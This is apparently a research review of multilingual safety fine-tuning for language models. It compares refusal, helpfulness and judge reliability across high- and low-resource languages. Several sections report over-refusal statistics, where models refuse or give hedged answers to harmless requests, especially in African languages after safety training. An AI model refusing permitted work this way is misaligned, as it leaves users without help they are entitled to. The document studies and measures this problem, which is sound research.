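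English-only data did the most harm in low-resource languages, as Marchisio and colleagues' results would suggest. Balanced data did more harm in high-resource languages, although it should have prevented the problem. French fell from 97.9% to 22.3% with balanced data but stayed at 97.4% when the mixture contained only the six high-resource languages, so the drop appeared only when the other six were included. Interference between languages that share parameters could explain this, though here the better-covered language was harmed. The balanced run was also twice as long, which could have contributed.

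DPO itself may contribute, though nobody has tested this. As Lambert notes, it often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer. If both are in French, this could make French text as a whole less likely and English answers more likely, even though none of the French training pairs contained an English answer.

The single-language runs are the cleanest comparison because each used the same number of examples. After training on Italian, French, Spanish or Portuguese alone, the 8B model still answered prompts in that language in the same language at least 95% of the time. After training on Latvian alone, the share of Latvian prompts answered in Latvian fell from 82.4% to 51.7%. The equivalent shares fell by 26 to 36 points for Lithuanian, Czech and Slovak, and by 12 to 14 points for Polish and Slovenian. Weak pretraining predicts this pattern except for German, a high-resource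 language, where training on German alone cut the share from 88.1% to 17.0%.

Data quality might explain the German result. A reviewer checked 100 samples per language, using English translations, and found that all the chosen answers were refusals. But only 57 of the 100 rejected German answers were dangerous, compared with 93 in English. Training a model to avoid harmless German text could plausibly make it avoid German. However, French had only 63 dangerous answers, and its run went well.

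The wrong-language answers were responses to harmful requests, so most of them were refusals, and a refusal in English withholds nothing the user should have had. On the harmless writing prompts, the balanced 8B model scored 4.27 for fluency in French, which it could hardly have done by answering in English. The switching therefore seems to have affected refusals much more than ordinary answers, at least in French. Some released models refuse in English, whether or not by design. For example, gpt-oss-20b, the safest model the team tested, almost always refused with the same English sentence.

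### Sending requests through English

The team also tried a workaround in which EuroLLM-9B, a model trained on European languages, translated each prompt into English, the Llama model answered in English, and EuroLLM translated the answer back. This raised the 8B models' scores in low-resource languages by up to about two points out of five, but the 70B models gained little.

The pretraining explanation predicts this result for a model that can do a task but has trouble reading or writing the language. The result doesn't show that safety training caused the trouble. The original instruction-tuned Llama 8B gained from translation too, so the pipeline mostly makes up for a weakness that existed before safety training. The gain also depends on EuroLLM's skill in Latvian and Lithuanian, so a developer working in Hausa would need an equally good translator for Hausa.

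### What the design can't separate

The English-only set is one twelfth the size of the balanced one, so any difference between those runs could come from either the amount of training or the languages. The 8B correctness results are still informative because, in low-resource languages, the smallest amount of safety data did the most damage. At 70B, balanced data did more damage than English-only data, so the two effects can't be separated.
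Training on 34,668 English examples, the size of the balanced set, would have separated them.

The 8B and 70B models also differ in more than size. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe their small starting model as an altered Llama 3.1 8B, but they link to a model with a different history. According to its card, Hugging Face's *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*, the linked model went through a round of DPO meant to repair the damage from removing refusals. An earlier ancestor was made by merging nine variants of Llama 3 8B, according to the hosting service Featherless' *mlabonne/Daredevil-8B* (2024). The large model is an altered Llama 3.1.

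Marchisio and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B answered entirely in the user's language only 46% of the time, compared with 99% for Llama 3.1 70B. The 8B model may therefore have switched to English because it belonged to the Llama 3 generation, and its size may have mattered little.

The languages are also only moderately low-resource, since even Latvian is far better covered than Khmer or Yoruba. The experiment has no control that got the same amount of fine-tuning on harmless data, as one of the two copies did in Yoon and colleagues' matched Qwen3 8B run, so the losses could come from further training of any kind.

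### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on their 1,000 harmless examples. Each run used the examples in one language, either English or one of the eight translations, and they ran each combination of model and language three times. They then tested the models on 440 harmful prompts, in English and in the language of training.

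Training on harmless data changed how the models responded to harmful prompts, often substantially. In about two thirds of the combinations of model and non-English language, training in the non-English language raised compliance in that language by a larger factor than English training raised it in English. This is partly an effect of measuring by ratio. After training in the same language, Gemma-3 1B's compliance with harmful prompts rose from 30.2% to 65.5% in English and from 16.6% to 42.0% in Hindi. Hindi rose by a larger factor (2.5 compared with 2.2), but English rose by more percentage points (35 compared with 25). Portuguese rose more than English on both measures, from 17.7% to 60.3%.

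The change in compliance was not consistently related to the amount of text in a language. In the two models with 1 billion parameters, compliance rose more in languages with more resources, but in the other four models the link was not statistically significant. Larger internal changes did not reliably produce larger changes in behaviour either. In five of the six models, training in English moved the internal harmfulness direction furthest, yet it often changed compliance least. Smaller internal shifts from non-English training sometimes changed behaviour more, increasing compliance in Llama models and refusal in the larger Gemma and Qwen models.

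Qwen3 0.6B is the case most relevant to helpfulness. After training in Hindi, it complied with 4.8% of the harmful Hindi prompts, down from 42.3%. But it also became less likely to comply with harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was breaking down rather than becoming safer. Someone who saw only the finished model might have diagnosed over-refusal, but the training data contained no refusals. The team tested harmless requests only in English, so the experiment can't show whether the loss of helpfulness was greater in Hindi.

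Larger models were usually more stable, as the capacity explanation predicts, but Gemma-3 4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts after Portuguese training as before. Effects were still uneven in a smaller check on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, in English and Hindi. In Llama 3.1 8B, English training raised compliance with harmful English prompts more than Hindi training did.

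So any kind of fine-tuning can shift behaviour by different amounts in different languages, and part of what RefusEU measured may have little to do with refusals. The table compares each explanation's predictions with the results of both experiments.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak pretraining | Low-resource languages lose more even with equal data | Yes for correctness at both sizes; the difference in knowledge scores is within noise |
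| Weak pretraining | Fine-tuning in one language disturbs thinly covered languages most | Mostly yes for wrong-language answers, except in German; no clear pattern in Hawkins and colleagues' models |
| Weak pretraining | Working through English helps | Yes at 8B, little at 70B; it also helps models without the new safety training |
| Limited capacity | The gap shrinks in a larger model | Yes for wrong-language answers; no for knowledge; for correctness, only slightly, and only as a share of the points above the minimum score |
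| Limited capacity | Adding languages to the mixture harms the others | Yes at 8B, but the worst harm fell on French, and the run was twice as long |
| Poor safety data | The gap closes when the examples are written in each language | No for correctness, though the examples were not equally good in every language |
| Threshold fitted to English | Safety examples in each language improve protection there | Yes at 70B, no at 8B |
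| Threshold fitted to English | The extra loss consists of harmless requests refused | Not measured; the 70B results in Latvian would fit |

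## What this implies for training languages with few speakers online

The four explanations recommend different remedies, and each remedy needs something that a small language may lack.

| If the cause is | The remedy is | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak pretraining | More text in the language before safety fine-tuning | Text, and computing power for further pretraining |
| Limited capacity | A larger model | Computing power, both for training and for every answer afterwards |
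| Poor safety data | Examples that native speakers write or correct | Native speakers willing to read harmful material |
| A threshold fitted to English | Recalibration with a few labelled examples | 100 to 200 labelled prompts that resemble real requests |

All four also need a reliable judge, because otherwise the developer can't tell whether the remedy worked.

Text is probably the hardest of these to get, and nobody knows how much would be enough, since the ALMA comparison added text in the wrong languages. A larger model is easier to get but may still lose helpfulness. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that their 70B model stayed safe with minimal loss of performance, yet its written answers in low-resource languages lost 0.84 points out of five. Most training methods published in 2026 therefore try to reuse the refusal behaviour a model already has in English.

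### Learning from the model's own English behaviour

The method in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* needs translated prompts but no prewritten answers. The same model acts as teacher and student. For a harmful prompt in English and Bengali, the teacher receives both versions and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali, while the student receives only the Bengali version. The student generates an answer, and at each step both compute a probability for every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, while the teacher's parameters stay frozen. In an alternative version, the teacher generates the answer.

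Some tokens matter more to a refusal than others, so the method gives each one a weight:

weight = teacher's confidence × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred token)

If the teacher's confidence is 0.9 and the student gives the preferred token a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.72. If the student gives it 0.95, the weight falls to 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on the points where the teacher's confidence is high and the student gives the preferred token a low probability.

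The team trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on XSafety prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested them in ten languages. Swahili was not in the training data, but Llama 3 8B's failure rate on MultiJail in Swahili fell from 69.5% to 4.1% when the student model wrote the answers. An epoch of training took 2.1 hours on one GPU.

The team tested general ability with MMMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in 15 languages. They compared their method with ordinary DPO and with *MPO* (2025), which trains a model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones as strongly in other languages as in English. Both baselines used answers written by GPT-4o. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy in four of the languages.

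| Further safety training | Spanish | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.09 | 38.54 | 36.43 | 30.59 |
| DPO | 52.95 | 30.66 | 17.38 | 12.97 |
| MPO | 55.03 | 38.41 | 35.94 | 30.23 |
| Self-distillation, teacher writes | 53.82 | 37.82 | 34.08 | 27.50 |
| Self-distillation, student writes | 55.13 | 38.54 | 36.25 | 30.51 |

After DPO, scores fell 19 points in Swahili and nearly 18 in Yoruba, but only 0.9 in English (from 62.46 to 61.56). These gaps are far larger than any Krasnodębska and colleagues found on a knowledge test. Guessing would earn about 25%, so a model that scores 13% has probably stopped giving valid answers to many questions. Its score on mathematics problems in Swahili rose from 30.4% to 34.8%, so it hadn't simply lost its ability in Swahili. In Telugu, however, the mathematics score fell from 33.2% to 19.2%.

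The damage depended on the model. Training on the same DPO data lowered the scores of the two Qwen models and Llama 2 by at most 0.54 points in Swahili or Yoruba. A developer therefore can't assume that a recipe that did little damage in one model family will do little in another.

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), by Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, aimed to reduce harm under both global and local preferences. Among later methods, self-distillation with student-written answers is the clearest case of safety training with no measured loss of general ability. Llama 3's average score over the 15 languages was 48.17 before training and 48.16 after. The MPO paper also reports no loss of general multilingual utility, and the retest in the table is broadly consistent with that.

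In Yoruba, though, "no loss" is weak evidence, because Llama 3 started only 5.6 points above guessing and the test could reveal a collapse but not a moderate decline. Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. Qwen3 8B's mathematics score in English rose from 51.6% to 84.0% after self-distillation on safety prompts, probably because the model presented its answers differently. The team published no refusal rates for harmless requests in any language. Its training prompts came entirely from a safety benchmark, and the team acknowledges that a low failure rate doesn't guarantee that the teacher never over-refuses.

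### Training only the shared safety pathways

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to protect general ability by changing very few parameters. For each language, they collect 802 harmful prompts with refusals and 1,000 ordinary prompts with answers. They then find the neurons (individual units in the network) that contribute most to the refusals but not to the ordinary answers.

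Next, they link two neurons in neighbouring layers if the neurons tend to activate together on harmful prompts, or if changing one noticeably changes the other. The linked neurons form a safety pathway. English and other languages share part of their pathways. Disabling the shared part in Llama 3.1 8B raised the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 31.4% to 52.7%, while disabling the same number of random links barely changed it.

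Finally, they fine-tune the model on harmful prompts and refusals in English and in translation, but update only the parameters on the English pathway, which make up less than 1% of the total. In Llama 3.1, the rate of harmful answers on MultiJail fell from 37.8% to 5.7% in Swahili and from 49.5% to 10.8% in Bengali.

Their explanation applies the dot product from the interference formula to the safety gradients of two languages. An English refusal example also improves refusal in Nepali if the two gradients agree on the shared pathway. Agreement was generally weaker in languages with less pretraining text, so these languages depend more on safety examples of their own. English data was not enough by itself for Qwen3 8B, which still gave harmful answers to 23.4% of the MultiJail prompts after English-only training, compared with 8.3% when the data included translations.

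The evidence on helpfulness is thinner. Miao and colleagues report general ability as an average over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. Llama 3.1's average on MMMLU fell from 51.85 to 51.40. If Swahili accounted for the whole decline, its score fell 2.25 points, and it could have fallen further if other languages improved.

They also measured over-refusal on XSTest but did not break it down by language. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama 3.1 but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. For Qwen3, that would mean 14 refusals instead of 4 on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, although they describe the rates as comparable to the original models'.

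### A consistency loss across languages

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the loss of an existing safety training run in one language. The model processes the same prompt in several languages, and the extra term falls as the vectors representing these versions become more collinear (closer to lying on a single line). An update that trains the model to refuse the English prompt should then affect the other versions too. Like self-distillation, this method needs translated prompts but no answers in the low-resource languages.

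A consistency loss based on cosine similarity can align the directions of two vectors but not their lengths. The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so training would rotate one towards the other. But (3, 1) and (0.3, 0.1) already have a cosine similarity of 1, so training would leave them unchanged, even though the second is a tenth as long. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages produce a weaker harmfulness signal. A loss that changed only direction would leave that signal weak, and the model might still answer the prompt.

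The term also acts on versions of the same prompt in different languages, whereas over-refusal depends on how far harmless prompts lie from harmful ones within a language. Pulling a Khmer prompt towards its English version could widen that distance if English separates harmless and harmful prompts well, or it could leave the distance unchanged. Bu and colleagues report better safety with "limited impact on general model utility". That is encouraging, but a developer working in Khmer would still need refusal rates on harmless Khmer prompts.

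### Templates in 60 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues report over-refusal rates for individual languages, including several with very little web text. Their pipeline translates each harmful prompt as a template with placeholders for the harmful words, writes two paraphrases of it, and has a second model check the template and the translation. It then fills the placeholders with harmful terms, harmless terms, or local references such as an extremist group in the relevant country. Each harmful prompt therefore has a harmless version with nearly the same wording.

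The resulting dataset has about 1.8 million training prompts in 44 languages and a separate test set in 60. Native or fluent speakers rated a sample from 11 languages at 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They often rejected a harmless label because the softened prompt still seemed harmful, so the over-refusal rates below may be too high.

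The team fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on this data and then applied DPO. The table shows the percentage of harmless twins refused before and after both steps. Each group figure is the average of the published rates for its languages. The high-resource group is the nine languages other than English that Aziz and colleagues place in their top tier, and the African group is Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu.

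| Model | English, before | English, after | High-resource, before | High-resource, after | African, before | African, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 20.8 | 6.2 | 14.5 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 10.3 | 10.1 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 0.6 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

After safety fine-tuning, every model refused more harmless prompts in the five African languages, but the same number or fewer in English. Relative to English, the extra over-refusal was about 20 points in Apertus, 15 in Olmo and 4 in Llama. Olmo was the only model in which the high-resource languages also got worse.

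In Yoruba, the training cut Apertus's rate of harmful answers to harmful prompts from 26.7% to 1.2%, but raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts from 0% to 27.3%. The model had learned to refuse in Yoruba without learning to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones as well as it does in English. The rates for single languages are noisy, and at least some are based on fewer than 30 scored answers, so the pattern across models is better evidence than any one figure.

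Averages also make the safety results in the smallest languages look better than they are. After training, the average rate of harmful answers was at most 1.2 points higher in languages missing from the training data than in those included. But Apertus's rate was 6.9% in Hausa and 9.7% in Zulu, compared with an average of 1.1% in the languages included in its training.

Neuwinger and colleagues report that the training lowered Llama-3.1's score on MMLU, the original knowledge test, from 72.0 to 63.6, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.0 to 68.5. They do not split these results by language, so they can't show whether scores fell more in Yoruba than in English.

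### Mixing in helpful data and harmless look-alikes

In the supervised stage of this training, harmful prompts had 10.5% of the weight, harmless prompts (mostly counterparts of the harmful ones) had 16%, and general instruction data had 73.5%. The team also trained versions without the general data, which shows what that data contributed.

| Starting model and data | Following instructions | Knowledge (MMLU) | Harmless cybersecurity requests refused | Harmless twins refused outside English |
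|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, with general data | 67.8 | 59.1 | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Apertus 8B, without | 46.8 | 52.6 | 38.7% | 12.5% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B, with general data | 73.2 | 57.7 | 5.2% | 15.6% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B, without | 67.3 | 63.4 | 66.6% | 10.9% |

General data made both models better at following instructions and stopped them from refusing one category of harmless requests. It did not reduce refusals of the harmless counterparts of harmful requests, and it improved knowledge in one model but reduced it in the other. Adding only ordinary helpful examples in a small language is therefore unlikely to teach a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

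The DPO stage targeted that boundary more directly. For Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs taught the model to prefer a helpful answer over an unnecessary refusal. In languages other than English, DPO reduced the share of harmless twins refused from 13.4% to 6.3% in Apertus, from 14.1% to 5.3% in Llama-3.1 and from 28.4% to 19.8% in Olmo. After this stage, all three models gave harmful answers to less than 3% of the harmful prompts. This is good evidence that preference pairs made mostly of harmless prompts can undo much of the over-refusal from supervised fine-tuning. But no run left out the harmless twins, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from having them in each language.

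A second judge found that most of the extra refusals after supervised fine-tuning were partial or hedged, and few were outright. A cautious half-answer to a harmless question is still less helpful than a full one. Yoon and colleagues found thinner answers of this kind outside English, which a count of full refusals would miss.

### Evaluating answers without a trusted judge

A garbled answer is neither a refusal nor useful help to a wrongdoer, so researchers have to decide how to score it, and that choice can greatly change the result. After self-distillation with the teacher writing the answers, Qwen3 8B gave unsafe answers to 6.67% of the harmful Swahili prompts in MultiJail and invalid answers to 57.14%. Its unsafe rate is therefore 6.67% if invalid answers count as safe, 15.56% if they are excluded, and 63.81% if they count as unsafe.

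| Treatment of invalid answers | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as the team did | 63.8% |
| Count them as harmless | 6.7% |
| Leave them out | 15.6% |

In one example, the untrained model misread a Swahili question about prostitution as one about money for a wedding, then repeated a single phrase. After the training, the model recognised the harm while reasoning in English, but its Swahili answer was still nonsense. Both answers would count the same in a single failure rate.

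Counting garbled answers as harmless can make training appear to reduce safety. Olmo gave harmful answers to 5.8% of the Amharic prompts before the template training and to 23.1% afterwards, although Amharic was one of the training languages. The model may have been too incoherent in Amharic to say anything harmful until the general instruction data made it more fluent, but Neuwinger and colleagues did not test this.

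Different judges produce different harm rates even in English. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and found that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 14.6% of the English prompts in MultiJail. Neuwinger and colleagues used a different judge and found 1.6%, though they warn that their values are not comparable with published ones.

Agreement between automatic judges falls as text becomes scarcer, but mainly on harm. When Neuwinger and colleagues compared their judge with Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, Cohen's kappa for harmful answers was 0.53 in English, 0.40 in other high-resource languages and 0.31 in low-resource ones. For refusals of harmless prompts, agreement with another model was 0.89 in English and 0.84 in low-resource languages. An automatic judge can therefore probably count refusals in a low-resource language, but it is much less reliable for identifying harmful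 answers. Neither comparison tested whether a judge can tell if an answer is useful.

Adding judges helps less than it seems to. The self-distillation team had three models judge 280,000 answers, and all three agreed on about 85%, but the team notes that automatic judges can share the same errors. Its human check doesn't rule out such errors either, because the five annotators read English machine translations, which may turn broken Swahili into smooth English, or the reverse.

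Translation is more useful for detecting harm. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work in which translating text into English before classifying it worked better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages, but they warn that translation can lose the harmful intent. Oppong and colleagues call for evaluation that goes beyond translated benchmarks and refusal rates.

A developer can test a judge before relying on it. Native speakers could write 100 good answers, and the developer could scramble the words in copies of them. A judge that doesn't score the scrambled copies much lower can't measure helpfulness in that language. Son and colleagues found this weakness in Amharic using scrambling tests.

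If a judge is imperfect but its errors are known, a standard formula corrects its counts:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge labels 12% of a model's answers to harmless prompts as refusals. Native speakers check a sample and find that the judge catches 90% of real refusals but also labels 7% of other answers as refusals. The corrected refusal rate is (12 − 7) / (90 − 7), or about 6%. The judge's error rates must be measured in the language being tested and for each version of the model, because garbled answers may be harder for the judge to classify than fluent ones.

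### A decision for one language

Suppose a developer wants to offer an 8-billion-parameter assistant in a language that accounts for 0.01% of web pages. The developer has one GPU, a translator of moderate quality and four native speakers working part-time.

Before any safety training, the native speakers write 200 ordinary requests, 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless requests that look harmful. At least two speakers must agree on each label, because Neuwinger and colleagues' raters often rejected the harmless look-alikes. The speakers then sort the model's answers into useful, refused, garbled or irrelevant, and harmful. The developer runs the same test in English.

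Suppose a model gives useful answers to 60% of ordinary requests in a language, compared with 95% in English. That is poor, but high enough for safety training to reduce it measurably. If the figure were 15%, the developer should look for more text in the language, or translate requests into English and the answers back, before working on safety examples.

Recalibration takes the fewest resources, so the developer tries it first. On a separate set of 200 labelled prompts, the harmfulness signal separates harmful requests from harmless look-alikes with an AUC of only 0.70. If the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, catching 90% of the harmful requests would mean refusing about 70% of the look-alikes. The developer concludes that recalibration alone is not enough.

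The next step is self-distillation, which needs only translated prompts. The developer trains one copy of the model on harmful prompts alone. Another copy also gets harmless prompts that resemble them, with useful answers that native speakers have corrected. Because harmless fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour, a control copy gets the same amount of training on ordinary examples to isolate the effect of the safety data.

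The developer decides in advance when to stop the release. The release stops if the plausible loss of useful answers reaches 10 points, or if the plausible rate of harmful answers exceeds 10%. It also stops if harmful answers fell mainly because more answers were garbled.

| Result on 200 prompts of each kind | Control | Harmful prompts only | With harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests answered usefully | 60% | 58% | 59% |
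| Look-alikes answered usefully | 56% | 38% | 52% |
| Harmful requests given a harmful answer | 31% | 3% | 4% |
| Harmful requests given a garbled answer | 34% | 33% | 33% |

The copy trained on harmful prompts alone looks best if we measure only safety and ordinary requests, but it loses 18 points on the harmless look-alikes. If English lost 3 points in the same training, the low-resource language lost 15 points more.

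To find the margin of error, the developer counts the prompts on which the two copies differ. Here 40 look-alikes lost their useful answer and 4 gained one. For n prompts, the standard error is

standard error = √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n

This gives a standard error of 3.1 points, so the plausible loss runs from about 12 to 24 points, and the developer stops the release. For the copy that was also trained on look-alikes, suppose 20 requests lost a useful answer and 12 gained one. The loss is 4 points with a standard error of 2.8, so the plausible range runs from a small gain to a loss of 9.5 points, which narrowly passes. The harmful rate of 4% is based on 8 answers and could be as high as about 8%, which also passes. The developer should run the same calculation for ordinary requests, where the margin is about as wide.

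The native speakers then compare the copies' useful answers side by side without knowing which model wrote them, as the judge did in Yoon and colleagues' study. This helps them find answers that are still useful but have become vaguer. They can skip prompts where both answers are garbled, since those comparisons would only push the win rate towards 50%, but they should report how many they skipped.

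An assistant that passed these tests would still fail to give a useful answer to four in ten ordinary requests, and more safety data would not fix that. The developer could reasonably release it with a clear warning, hold it back until more text is available, or offer answers translated through English.
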